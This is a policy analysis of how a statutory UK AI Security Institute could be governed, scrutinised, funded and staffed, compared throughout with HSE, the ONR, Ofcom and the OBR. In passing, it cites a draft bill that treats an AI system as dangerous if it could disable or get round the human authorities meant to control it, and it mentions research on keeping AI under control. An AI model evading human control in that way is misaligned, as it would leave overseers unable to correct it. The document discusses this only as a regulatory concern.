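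The foreign-relations ground for ministerial directions would be dangerous in an AI statute. If AISI or an enforcer wrote a code on pre-release testing and the US government objected, a minister could lawfully order changes to preserve good relations.

HSE and the ONR are subject to broader powers. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Secretary of State can give HSE any directions they think fit about its functions, including directions that remove a function, but cannot give directions about enforcement in a particular case. A minister could therefore tell HSE to review how it inspects warehouses, but not to drop a prosecution of one warehouse company.

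The *Energy Act 2013* (2013) applies the same arrangement to the ONR, except that the Secretary of State can direct it in a particular case for nuclear security purposes, in exceptional circumstances relating to national security. The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) justify the general bar because ministers should not overrule an independent regulator's expertise, and the exception because the government may know more about security. Ministers must lay directions before Parliament, but if publishing one made under the exception would harm national security, they must instead tell Parliament that they have given it, and when.

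Ministers seem to need these powers rarely. Their reports to Parliament on the ONR for 2020–21 and 2024–25 record appointments and the laying of documents, but no directions. The ONR needs ministerial consent to publish guidance that touches on government policy on nuclear security, and in 2020–21 a minister consented to two pieces of security guidance. A similar rule for AISI would cover much of what it publishes, and a minister could delay a warning by not replying.

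In November 2025 Keir Starmer issued the *Prime Minister's strategic steer to the nuclear sector* (2025) to speed up nuclear projects, even though the Act allowed a binding direction. By March 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) was working with the government on a plan to simplify safety cases, according to its *Positive progress made on Nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). The ONR had other reasons to cooperate, including a critical review and the prospect of legislation, so it is again hard to tell how much the steer contributed.

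Until 2026 the work and pensions department sponsored the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the energy department held the power to direct it. In July 2026 the government announced that sponsorship would also move to the energy department (ONR, *ONR publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*, 2026). The department that wants new nuclear power stations will therefore both oversee the regulator's finances and be able to direct it, without any change to the wording of the direction power.

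### A direction that went wrong

In 2010 ministers formally directed Ofcom to revise the annual fees for some of the mobile networks' radio spectrum licences to reflect full market value. Ofcom set much higher fees in 2015, and the mobile company EE sued.

In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the new fees, holding that Ofcom had been wrong to think the direction left it no room to consider its other statutory duties. Ofcom later had to repay the mobile companies more than £200 million.

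Ofcom obeyed what it took to be a clear direction and still lost in court, because the Act that allowed the direction did not suspend Ofcom's other duties. If a minister directed a statutory AISI to speed up its assessments, the institute would still have to meet its safety objective, and someone could take it to court for cutting a test short. An Act should state what happens if a direction conflicts with the objective.

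### One test result under three objectives

Suppose AISI asks 100 people with no hacking experience to attack a simulated hospital network. Of the 50 who can use a new model, 15 lock the patient records, compared with 5 of the 50 who cannot use it.

The developer has two possible fixes. Retraining the model would reduce the number to 5 but delay the launch by four weeks. A filter, which the developer can add immediately, would reduce it to 7. In this example, the Act lets AISI decide which fix to require.

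If public safety were the only objective, the clause might read: "The institute's objective is to protect the public from serious harm caused by frontier AI." AISI would then probably require retraining. The difference between 5 and 7 could easily be chance, but the filter might really be worse, and the objective would give AISI no reason to consider the four-week delay. A court might still expect AISI to act proportionately, but the developer's lost sales would carry little weight.

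Parliament might give the institute a primary safety objective and a secondary growth objective: "So far as is consistent with that objective, the institute must promote economic growth." Under this wording, AISI would probably accept the filter, because its test cannot show that the filter is less safe and the growth objective would therefore decide the matter. If 12 people had succeeded despite the filter, the safety objective would have taken priority and the launch would have been delayed.

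Ties like this would be common because tests with people are expensive and therefore small. A growth objective that Parliament meant to be secondary could then decide many difficult cases. A duty to have regard to the cost of delay would be safer, because AISI could consider the four-week delay and still choose retraining.

**National security alone.** The clause might read: "The institute's objective is to protect the United Kingdom's national security from threats arising from frontier AI." AISI would first have to decide whether the result fell within this objective. A hostile state that shut down hospitals across the country would clearly threaten national security, but a teenager who locked one hospital's records for a ransom might not. If AISI repeated the test with skilled hackers, like those a hostile state employs, and found that the model hardly helped them, it could decide not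 to require either fix.

A national security objective would also give ministers more influence over what counts as a threat. The National Security and Investment Act does not define national security, and LetterOne's defeat shows how far a court will defer to ministers on it. However, a statute could define the term broadly enough for AISI to study loss of control. ControlAI's draft bill treats an AI system as a danger to the country's security if it could cause serious damage by disabling or getting round the human authorities meant to control it.

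Ministers have already made a choice of this kind without asking Parliament. In a December 2025 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP complained that the government had shifted AISI's remit from safety to security and wanted equal weight for both. If an Act had included either of the first two objectives, a minister could still have renamed the institute but could not have told it to stop protecting the public from other serious harms.

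The first objective with a duty to consider costs looks like the best of these options. Its weakness is that somebody has to define "serious harm".

### Who decides what "safe" means

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, proposed five tests for an AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The tests include questions about who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene.

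The first two questions need different kinds of answer. AISI's scientists are best placed to say that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 30%, but they have no special authority to say how many extra attacks on hospitals the country should accept in return for better software and faster medical research. Earlier work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, based on a literature review and interviews with testers and developers, also found that evaluations alone could not establish that a product was safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. AISI's tests therefore could not support a statutory duty to certify models as safe.

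The case for ministerial control is that elected people should decide how much risk the public bears, because voters can remove them. The current government holds this view strongly. It wants decisions "ultimately reached by those elected and empowered to choose", according to HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a September letter to all ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Government unveils shift towards public control of vital utilities* (2026) reports that Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, announced on 25 November that ministers would move powers from non-departmental public bodies to departments. The announcement was mainly about energy and water, but a proposal for an arm's-length AISI would meet the same objection.

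In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue that ministers should set clear priorities for regulation in general and defend proportionate risk-taking, because governments are always under pressure to add rules whose costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services, not on departments' own budgets.

In practice ministers often avoid that responsibility. The National Audit Office found that the government was urging regulators to be less risk-averse but had not asked departments to say how much risk they would accept. It gave the example of mortgages, where looser lending rules help more people buy homes but also mean that more of them will lose those homes. A regulator that follows such a policy without a stated limit takes the blame when repossessions rise. AISI would be in the same position if ministers told it to support investment without saying which dangers they would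 tolerate.

The case for insulating the institute from ministers starts from the fact that they face pressure to compromise testing before any resulting harm appears. A company may offer to build a data centre and create jobs now, while an attack that a hurried test failed to predict may come under another government. Pressure from allies is also immediate, and a minister who needs American help on defence may find it hard to refuse a request about one model.

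The first argument is strongest for general limits and the second for individual models, so they conflict less than they seem to. Ministers could publish a limit in advance, for instance on how far a model may raise a novice's chance of carrying out a serious attack, and ask the Commons to approve it. AISI would decide whether each model met the limit. To let through a model that exceeded it, ministers would have to change the limit for every developer and defend the change in public. HSE already works with general limits on the risk of death, although limits for AI would have to rest on test results instead of probabilities.

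Ministers' power to direct AISI could follow their power to direct the ONR, with a bar on directions about particular models and a duty to lay every direction before Parliament. Copying the ONR's national security exception would be a mistake. Security is only one part of the ONR's work, but almost any serious finding by AISI could count as a national security matter, so the exception could apply to most directions. If ministers insisted on an exception, the Act could let them withhold only technical details that would help an attacker, and let AISI tell the public that a direction exists.

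The reporting duties would need protection too. In the September letter, ministers promised to repeal thousands of consultation and reporting requirements that they consider unnecessary, and they might be willing to repeal a rule that makes them disclose their own orders.

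## Appointing, removing and questioning the leadership

Even a minister who cannot direct AISI could influence it by appointing a chair who shares their outlook. The government alone chose AISI's current leaders, and no rule gave MPs a say. These leaders are the two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and the vice-chair, Jade Leung, who gave up her full-time government jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that Leung would also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, but did not say how long she would serve as vice-chair.

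### Choosing a chair, step by step

Suppose an Act turned AISI into a non-departmental public body and the Cabinet Office needed a first chair. If the government brought the post under the Cabinet Office's *Governance Code on Public Appointments* (2025), the process would run like this:

1. The minister agrees the job description, the pay, the length of the term and the members of an assessment panel. The panel must include an official and someone independent of both the department and the body.
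2. The department advertises the post. Candidates declare any conflicts of interest, which do not automatically rule them out.
3. The panel interviews candidates and gives the minister the names of everyone it considers suitable. It does not rank them unless the minister asks.
4. The minister chooses one of them, or rejects them all and starts again.
5. For some posts, a select committee can question the minister's preferred candidate in public before the minister confirms the appointment.
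6. The chair serves the agreed term, and ministers decide whether to offer another. Nobody should normally serve more than two terms in a row or more than ten years.

Ministers can appoint someone the panel thought unsuitable, or skip the competition in exceptional cases, but they must first consult the independent Commissioner for Public Appointments and give their reasons publicly. Since October 2025 the government has also had to list the posts in which the Prime Minister takes a strong interest, which would almost certainly include AISI's chair. The commissioner had complained that the undisclosed involvement of the Prime Minister's office made it harder to hold the government to account for delays (Shawcross, 2025).

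The government aims to fill a chair's post within four months of the closing date and other board posts within three, but appointments often take longer. According to the Institute for Government, only 12% of campaigns in 2024–25 finished within three months, and the average took more than seven.

### Hearings that advise and one that can veto

Before a pre-appointment hearing, the committee receives the candidate's CV and declared interests, and the number of people who applied, but not the other applicants' names. It asks about the candidate's professional competence and personal independence, then usually publishes a report. A minister who goes ahead despite the committee's concerns should write to its chair and answer each one, according to guidance from the Cabinet Office (2026), but does not have to change the decision.

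The Cabinet Office's May 2026 list of posts subject to pre-appointment hearings includes the chairs of Ofcom, the CMA and the Building Safety Regulator, but not those of HSE, the ONR or the MHRA. AISI is not on the list either. A statutory AISI would have a good case for inclusion, because one of the tests is whether a body's credibility depends on its leader being visibly independent of ministers. The Secretary of State, the committee's chair and the Cabinet Office must all agree to add a post. If AISI stayed where it is, two of those agreements would come from the same department.

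Researchers disagree about how much the hearings achieve. *Pre-appointment scrutiny hearings* (Hazell, 2018) describes a study by the Constitution Unit at University College London of 70 hearings held between 2010 and 2016. Nine hearings raised concerns. Four of the candidates in those hearings withdrew, and two took the job but later resigned. Hazell concluded that hearings had more effect than MPs realised. The four withdrawals are good evidence for this, but the two resignations are weaker evidence because people leave jobs for many reasons. Democratic Audit's *Select committee pre-appointment hearings have helped rebalance the relationship between the government* (2015) counted 13 difficult cases in 59 hearings, a higher rate, but its figure includes candidates who merely divided a committee.

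The committee has little power if a criticised candidate refuses to withdraw. In February 2018 the Commons culture committee unanimously rejected Tina Stowell, a former Conservative leader of the House of Lords, as chair of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The MPs doubted her experience of charities and her political neutrality. Matt Hancock, then Culture Secretary, appointed her anyway.

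Later that year the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee found that ministers had rejected most negative reports, "sometimes apparently out of hand", as Civil Service World's *PACAC calls for MPs to be given a vote* reported. The committee called for a Commons vote in such cases in its press release, *Ministers should need Commons vote to override Committee recommendations on pre-appointment hearings*. The 2026 guidance still leaves the decision to the minister.

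The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* goes further for the OBR. The Chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint the chair and the two other members who lead the forecasting. Each serves a five-year term and can serve no more than two. The committee has consented to all three chairs since 2010, so the veto's effect, if any, has been to discourage Chancellors from nominating people the committee might reject.

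The latest appointment of an OBR chair shows how hard a veto can be to use. The previous chair resigned in December 2025, but the Chancellor did not nominate a successor, the economist Jonathan Haskel, until June 2026. The committee questioned him on 15 July and consented the next day. According to a summary of its report, *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel* (2026), the committee rebuked the Treasury for the compressed timetable and warned that future committees need not rush. But refusing consent would have left the OBR without a chair for even longer, with an autumn Budget approaching.

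A similar veto would suit AISI, provided ministers had to nominate someone several months before the current leader's term ended. But Hazell notes that hearings favour candidates who are used to public life, and the best person to lead a technical body like AISI might be a scientist who has never faced MPs.

### Grounds for removal

The founding Act limits the minister's reasons for dismissing a chair. The dismissal rules for HSE are in a schedule to the 1974 Act headed *Additional Provisions Relating to the Constitution etc*, those for the ONR are in the *Energy Act 2013* and those for Ofcom are in the *Office of Communications Act 2002*.

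| Leader | Who appoints | MPs' role in the choice | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE chair | Secretary of State | None required | Six months' absence, bankruptcy, illness, or being "unable or unfit" in the minister's opinion |
| ONR chair | Secretary of State | None required | Six months' absence, bankruptcy, a criminal conviction, a conflict of interest, misbehaviour or unfitness |
| Ofcom chair | Secretary of State | Advisory hearing | Bankruptcy, a conflict of interest, misbehaviour or unfitness |
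| OBR chair | Chancellor | Treasury Committee's consent | Three months' absence, bankruptcy, misconduct, or being unable, unfit or unwilling to do the job; the committee must consent |
| MHRA chief executive | Permanent secretary | None | No statutory list; civil service employment rules apply |

None of these Acts lets a minister dismiss a chair simply for disagreeing with the government. HSE's Act gives the minister the most latitude, because it refers to the minister's own opinion of whether the chair is fit. Ofcom's Act requires the minister to announce a removal, give the person reasons and publish them if the person asks.

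The OBR's chair has the strongest protection against dismissal, though George Osborne first resisted it. As Chancellor in 2010, he argued that letting MPs decide on dismissals might undermine the chair's independence. Phillips (2010) reported that within about a week Osborne accepted that the chair should not be dismissed at the "whim of the chancellor".

The MHRA's chief executive has no such protection, but a minister cannot formally sack a civil servant. The permanent secretary manages senior staff and can move them to other work without showing that they did anything wrong. AISI's directors are in much the same position.

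An Act for AISI would also need a rule on conflicts of interest, and Ofcom's Act is a useful model. It requires the minister to be satisfied, before appointing a non-executive member, that the person has no interest likely to prejudice their work, and to check again from time to time.

These rules do not affect reappointment. A minister who dislikes a chair's findings can let the term run out without giving a reason, and a chair who wants a second term has a motive to avoid offending the minister. The head of the NAO serves a single ten-year term, which avoids this problem. AISI's chair could also serve a single term, perhaps of seven years.

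### The competition regulator's chair in 2025

On 21 January 2025 the government announced that Marcus Bokkerink, who had chaired the CMA since 2022, was stepping down. Doug Gurr replaced him as interim chair. Gurr was director of the Natural History Museum and had previously run Amazon's British and Chinese businesses, according to the press release *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025).

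A ministerial statement to Parliament, *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), called Bokkerink's departure a resignation. But the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported that ministers had forced him out because the CMA had not convinced them that it was focused enough on growth. Government sources said ministers wanted to send a signal while the Chancellor and Business Secretary were seeking investment at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

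Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, defended the change, saying that Bokkerink had a different strategic approach and that he recognised he should make way for someone who shared the government's mission (Alliance News, *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor*, 2025). On this view, ministers who answer to voters for the economy may choose a chair who agrees with their priorities, so long as they leave individual cases alone. The chief executive stayed in post, and independent panels continued to decide major mergers.

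Bokkerink's statement supports a more worrying interpretation. According to Retail Week, he warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests". Critics also objected that the new chair came from the kind of company the CMA is supposed to police.

Both readings can be partly right, but the case is poor evidence that statutory grounds protect a regulator's leader. Ministers did not publicly accuse Bokkerink of misbehaviour or unfitness, and because he resigned, they did not have to. The rule that a minister must announce a removal at Ofcom does not cover resignations. Even the Treasury Committee's veto over dismissing the OBR's chair does not stop a chair from resigning under private pressure.

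The replacement also avoided early scrutiny by MPs, who held Gurr's pre-appointment hearing on 24 February 2026, when he had already been interim chair for 13 months (transcript of *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, thought Gurr's career in big technology companies could present a conflict of interest, according to openDemocracy's *Nothing to see here*. The committee approved him with reservations, including about the CMA's approach to enforcement, the law firm Macfarlanes wrote in *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope*.

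The same could happen at AISI. If its chair resigned during a dispute over one developer's model, ministers could install a former executive of that developer as interim chair the same day. Parliament could make this harder by requiring a hearing for any interim chair who serves longer than three months. It could also require ministers to publish their letters to a chair who leaves early. Neither rule would prevent a forced resignation, but MPs would learn of one sooner.

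### Who answers to Parliament

A directorate answers to Parliament through its minister, who replies to oral and written questions. Officials can appear before select committees, but under the Osmotherly Rules they should not reveal their advice to ministers or disagreements between departments. Select committees can summon witnesses, but they need a vote of the whole House to force a department to hand over its papers.

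The accounting officer is a partial exception because they answer personally for public money. If a minister orders spending that the accounting officer considers improper or poor value, the accounting officer can demand the order in writing and must then tell the NAO. They could do this, for example, if a minister ordered AISI to spend its testing budget on promoting British AI companies.

In an **executive agency**, the chief executive takes on this role for the agency's own budget. Ministers often pass MPs' detailed questions to the chief executive, who replies by letter. The chief executive is still a civil servant, with the same limits on discussing advice.

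The leaders of a **non-departmental public body** answer for the decisions that its Act gives them, while the minister answers for its budget and for the system as a whole. The leaders can tell MPs that ministers ignored their advice, unless the Act makes that advice confidential. A statutory office can give its holder the same freedom. The OBR's staff are civil servants, yet Richard Hughes, as its chair, could criticise ministers before MPs for their response to its long-term report.

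A **non-ministerial department** sends its own chief executive or board members to committees.

The NAO can audit the institute under any of these forms. Its value-for-money studies can examine whether a body uses its resources well, but not whether the policy behind it is right. For instance, it could report that AISI was finishing its tests too late to influence releases, but not that Britain should license frontier models. The Commons Public Accounts Committee then questions the accounting officer about the findings, and the government replies.

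A body independent of ministers can have little supervision if MPs seldom use these powers. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee concluded in February 2024 that Parliament's scrutiny of regulators was inadequate. It recommended an Office for Regulatory Performance, which would study regulators and support parliamentary committees much as the NAO supports the Public Accounts Committee.

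MPs paid unusual attention to frontier AI in autumn 2026, after a dispute with Washington and a run of incidents. Parliament's attention to a statutory AISI should not depend on such events, so the institute's Act could require the chair to appear before a committee every year after publishing an annual report.

### Which committee, and what it could see

Select committees are organised by department, so AISI's move to the Cabinet Office would normally put it under the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee. That committee knows the civil service well but has less experience of AI than the business committee, which has already examined AISI, or the Science and Technology Committee, which used to scrutinise DSIT. On 15 September the Science and Technology Committee heard from six witnesses about the reorganisation, none of them from AISI.

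If three committees share responsibility, each can assume that another is watching. Parliament could avoid this by naming one committee in the Act, as it did for the OBR. The Act would have to allow for changes to the committee's name and remit, because the Business and Trade Committee, which questioned Gurr in February, has since become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

None of these committees has a right to see AISI's classified findings. Ministers can brief committee members privately, but ministers choose what to share. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose MPs and peers work under the Official Secrets Act, is better equipped to examine them. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and an agreement with the Prime Minister extends its remit to some other intelligence and security work, including in parts of the Cabinet Office. The committee and the Prime Minister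 could add AISI to that agreement without a new Act.

Ministers might resist, as they did in 2021 over the takeover screening regime. Peers voted to give the Intelligence and Security Committee confidential details of decisions, but the government persuaded the Commons to reject the change, arguing that the business committee should scrutinise the regime.

For AISI, one committee could question the leadership in public while the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) examined secret test results, such as how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The ISC sends its reports to the Prime Minister before publication, and the Prime Minister can require it to leave out material that would harm the intelligence agencies' work. The ISC must state in each report whether it has left anything out for that reason.

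## Where the money and the pay rules come from

Even if ministers could not direct AISI's tests or dismiss its chair, they could still weaken it by cutting its budget or by keeping pay so low that its specialists leave. British public bodies get their money in several ways, and who can cut it depends on how it is provided.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Department's own budget | A minister and senior officials divide the department's total among its units | The department, even during the year |
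| Grant in aid | A sponsor department pays the body out of its own budget | The sponsor department, usually once a year |
| Charges on industry | Companies pay for the work of regulating them | Whoever sets the fees, or companies that do less of what they pay for |
| Multi-year settlement | The government fixes any of these sums several years ahead | The next spending review, or a Chancellor who reopens the plan |

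### What AISI has received

The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, started in 2023 with £100 million. AISI's founding paper described this as DSIT "investing more than any other nation" in the safety of advanced AI. The June 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). DSIT (2025) published the yearly amounts that October, alongside those for ARIA and the National Measurement System, which funds the National Physical Laboratory.

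| £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 139 | 143 | 145 |

AISI's budget was therefore due to fall by 9% and then stay flat while AI companies grew quickly. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. DSIT said the money was meant to "maintain current operations". ARIA's allocation was due to more than double because ministers gave it a higher priority, not because of its Act, which guarantees no minimum sum.

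DSIT also called the four-year figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes that underspent or performed poorly. Nine months later DSIT no longer existed, and peers pressed the new government to explain what would happen to AI and science funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

Money normally follows a unit to its new department. When cyber teams left the Cabinet Office for DSIT, for example, the Cabinet Office recorded a transfer of £58.1 million. AISI's budget should likewise move with it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, but the Cabinet Office can then weigh that budget against everything else it does.

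On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an "additional £120 million" for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money was part of a Budget package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The Treasury's announcement did not say which years the money covers. If AISI received it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. However, the next spending review, which HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed for 2027, could replace the figures for later years.

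AISI spends some of this on outside research. Its £5 million Challenge Fund gives researchers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a consortium that Narayan told MPs would distribute up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the consortium's backers when it began in 2025, so AI companies already help pay for research that AISI organises.

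### A statutory duty to pay did not protect HSE

The 1974 Act requires the Secretary of State to pay HSE whatever the minister considers appropriate and the Treasury approves. Despite this duty, HSE's government grant fell from about £230 million in 2009–10 to about £125 million a decade later, before allowing for inflation, and HSE lost about a third of its staff. A similarly worded duty to fund AISI would protect it no better, because ministers would still decide the amount.

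HSE made up part of the loss by charging businesses that seriously break health and safety law. Since October 2012, they have had to pay for the time an inspector spends identifying the breach and helping to put it right. The rate was £174 an hour in 2024–25, so a 20-hour case cost the business £3,480. A business that follows the law pays nothing for an ordinary inspection.

The scheme gave HSE a financial reason to find faults. Martin Temple, who reviewed HSE for the government in 2014, thought this damaged its reputation for impartiality. He recommended ending the scheme unless ministers could break the link between the charges and HSE's funding, or show that the benefits outweighed the harm. HSE also judged disputes about its own bills until 2017, when it handed them to an independent panel after a company, OCS, took it to court.

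### Budgets with some protection from ministers

The OBR depends on the Treasury, the department whose plans it examines, for a budget of around £5 million a year. It would be hard for the Treasury to cut this money unnoticed, because the money has a separate line in the Treasury's Estimate, the annual request for funds that Parliament approves, and the OBR can send MPs its own memorandum about that line. AISI had a line in DSIT's research plan, which is not an Estimate, and a directorate cannot publicly contradict its department about what it needs.

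The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and political donations, has much stronger protection. Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, it sends its Estimate to a committee chaired by the Speaker of the House of Commons. The committee consults the Treasury, considers the latest report on the Commission by the head of the NAO, and then decides whether the sum is consistent with the Commission doing its job economically and effectively. It can change the sum before the Commons votes, but must explain any departure from the Treasury's advice.

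Ministers sit on the committee but do not control the Commission's budget. Parliament chose this system because the Commission investigates ministers' own parties. That reason, like the one for the NAO's arrangement, hardly applies to AISI. Giving AISI a separate line in the Cabinet Office's Estimate and a right to write to MPs about it would be much simpler, and would show MPs any cut before the Commons approved it.

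### How regulators charge companies

The bodies in the table below differ in how much they depend on industry for funding and how they divide the cost among payers. The sizes are rounded figures for the mid-2020s.

| Body | Size | Main source of money | How it charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 3,000 staff | Government | By the hour for breaches, and for work on hazardous sites |
| ONR | 700 staff, £100 million a year | Nuclear companies, which pay over nine-tenths | By the staff time spent on each company |
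| MHRA | 1,300 staff | Fees, plus money from the health department | A set fee for each application and a yearly fee for each licence |
| Ofcom | 1,500 staff, £200 million a year | Companies | Mostly by revenue |
| OBR | 50 staff, £5 million a year | Treasury | It does not charge |

The MHRA's fees pay for decisions that companies need before they can sell their products. The agency kept its fee income in a separate trading fund until April 2022, when its finances moved into the health department's budget. It still charges companies, but now has less freedom to save a surplus for a bad year.

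Ofcom's way of funding online safety regulation is the most useful model for AI. A company pays a fee if its worldwide revenue from services covered by the Online Safety Act is at least £250 million, unless its British revenue from those services is under £10 million. Ofcom expected the fee to be between 0.02% and 0.03% of that worldwide revenue. Large American companies pay most of the cost, and small websites pay nothing, even if they take up much of Ofcom's time.

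AISI could not copy any of these methods today, because the Treasury's rules require an Act of Parliament before a public body can impose a compulsory charge. The rules also normally limit the charge to the cost of the work.

### An illustration: splitting AISI's bill five ways

If Parliament made five developers pay, in equal shares, the £60 million that DSIT planned for AISI in 2026–27, each would pay £12 million.

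If AISI charged by the hour instead, and its staff spent 60,000 hours a year on testing (roughly the working time of 40 people), it would have to charge £1,000 an hour. The developers and their hours are invented.

| Developer | Hours of testing | Equal share | Share by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24,000 | £12 million | £24 million |
| B | 15,000 | £12 million | £15 million |
| C | 12,000 | £12 million | £12 million |
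| D | 6,000 | £12 million | £6 million |
| E | 3,000 | £12 million | £3 million |

The £1,000 hourly rate is nearly six times HSE's because it covers AISI's computing, research and grants as well as its testers' time. Developers could reasonably object to paying for grants to university researchers. If testing made up half of AISI's costs, a fairer rate would be £500 an hour. Developer A would then pay £12 million, and taxpayers would cover the other £30 million.

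Either sum is small for the largest companies. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion, or roughly £5.5 billion, on computing power in 2024. An equal share of AISI's budget, £12 million, would have been about 0.2% of that, and developer A's £24 million about 0.4%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent around $91 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, and £12 million is less than 0.02% of that.

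An equal split could still hurt a small developer. A company with £100 million in revenue would pay 12% of it, which might keep a British newcomer out of the market. Ofcom avoids this by charging a percentage of revenue, but its 0.025% rate would be too low for AISI, because raising £60 million would require the paying companies to have £240 billion of qualifying revenue between them. If only sales of AI models counted, Parliament would need to set a higher rate or have taxpayers cover part of the cost.

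### Dependence on the companies AISI tests

AISI's findings could lose credibility if fees from the companies it tests pay its staff. The ONR and the MHRA have faced this problem for years. An Act can solve part of it by making the fee compulsory, so that a company cannot threaten to stop paying after a bad result. But the MHRA has thousands of customers, while in the illustration developer A would supply 40% of AISI's income. AISI's leaders would know this whenever they considered delaying one of A's models.

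Voluntary support is worse in this respect because the company can end it. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab cannot spend them on a rival's model. A lab that builds its work around them may find it hard to switch. AISI needs free access to models for testing, but it should not depend on developers' credits for its other work.

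Parliament could send developers' payments to the Treasury, which would then give AISI a fixed budget. Developers would still bear the cost, but AISI would not gain or lose by finding a fault. This would also avoid the problem Temple saw at HSE. However, the Treasury could keep the money and cut AISI's budget anyway, so MPs would need to see developers' payments and AISI's budget side by side.

### Income that disappears when a company stops cooperating

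Charging by the hour would reward a developer for refusing to be tested. If developer A withheld all its models, AISI would lose £24 million. It would have to cut its work or raise the rate for the other four from £1,000 to about £1,667 an hour, which would give them a reason to withhold theirs too. If developer B followed A, AISI would lose 65% of its income in total.

An interruption like the one in September 2026 would matter little if it lasted a few weeks, but a company that withdrew permanently could damage AISI's finances as well as its access. A yearly levy on every developer that sells a frontier model in Britain would solve most of this problem, because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it gave AISI access, though a developer that left the British market would stop paying.

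Some important models would bring in no revenue under any formula. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. AISI could test such a model without permission, but it might have no British company to bill. Either taxpayers would have to pay for the testing, or developers that do business in Britain would subsidise the testing of their competitors.

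### Charging companies that volunteered

If developers that let AISI test their models voluntarily were billed £12 million, their lawyers might advise them to stop. AISI could also lose the trust that the Tony Blair Institute feared it would lose as a regulator, without gaining any new power.

Charging developers makes sense only after an Act gives AISI a right of access, when they could no longer opt out of what they were paying for. Developers would also benefit if the Act set deadlines for AISI's tests, since a late result could delay a launch worth far more than the fee. Until AISI has that right, taxpayers are the only reliable source of funds, which is reasonable while its work mainly informs the government.

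### Pay

The business committee warned that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble people with the right skills. Those people can earn several times a civil service salary at the companies AISI tests.

AISI already gets round the normal pay scales by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. Its job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 in total. At the top level the allowance was larger than the salary, at £76,230 on top of £68,770. The £145,000 total was just below £150,000, the level above which Treasury rules had for years required a minister's approval.

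These limits come from the rules more than from a shortage of money. If AISI paid 100 specialists an average of £100,000, salaries would cost £10 million a year before pensions and tax. Doubling them would add another £10 million, a quarter of the annual amount if the new £120 million were spread over three years. But other officials would ask why a tester should earn more than the permanent secretary, and ministers would have to justify it.

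Since July 2026 AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office, which writes the civil service's annual pay guidance. This could make pay exceptions easier to obtain, though the Cabinet Office may be reluctant to break its own rules in public.

Civil service status restricts whom AISI can hire as well as what it can pay. Departments must normally hire through fair and open competition, which takes time, though they can make some short appointments without it. The civil service's nationality rules also exclude most people who are not British, Irish or Commonwealth citizens, though some Europeans are eligible. An American researcher would normally need a certificate stating that no suitably qualified British candidate was available. Many of the best-qualified people work in California, so the nationality rules could matter as much as salary.

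| Form | Who decides the budget | Could it charge developers? | Pay and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | Its department | Yes, if an Act lets the minister charge | Civil service rules, with approved allowances |
| Executive agency | Its department | Yes, if an Act lets the minister charge | Civil service rules, though the department can let it run its own pay scales |
| Non-departmental public body | Its sponsor department | Yes, if its Act allows | Its own contracts, usually within government pay guidance |
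| Non-ministerial department | The Treasury and Parliament | Yes, if an Act allows | Civil service rules, with some freedom over pay scales |
| Public corporation | Mostly its customers | Yes, and it must earn most of its income | The most freedom |
| National Audit Office | A committee of MPs, then the Commons | Yes, for some audits | Its own pay and contracts |

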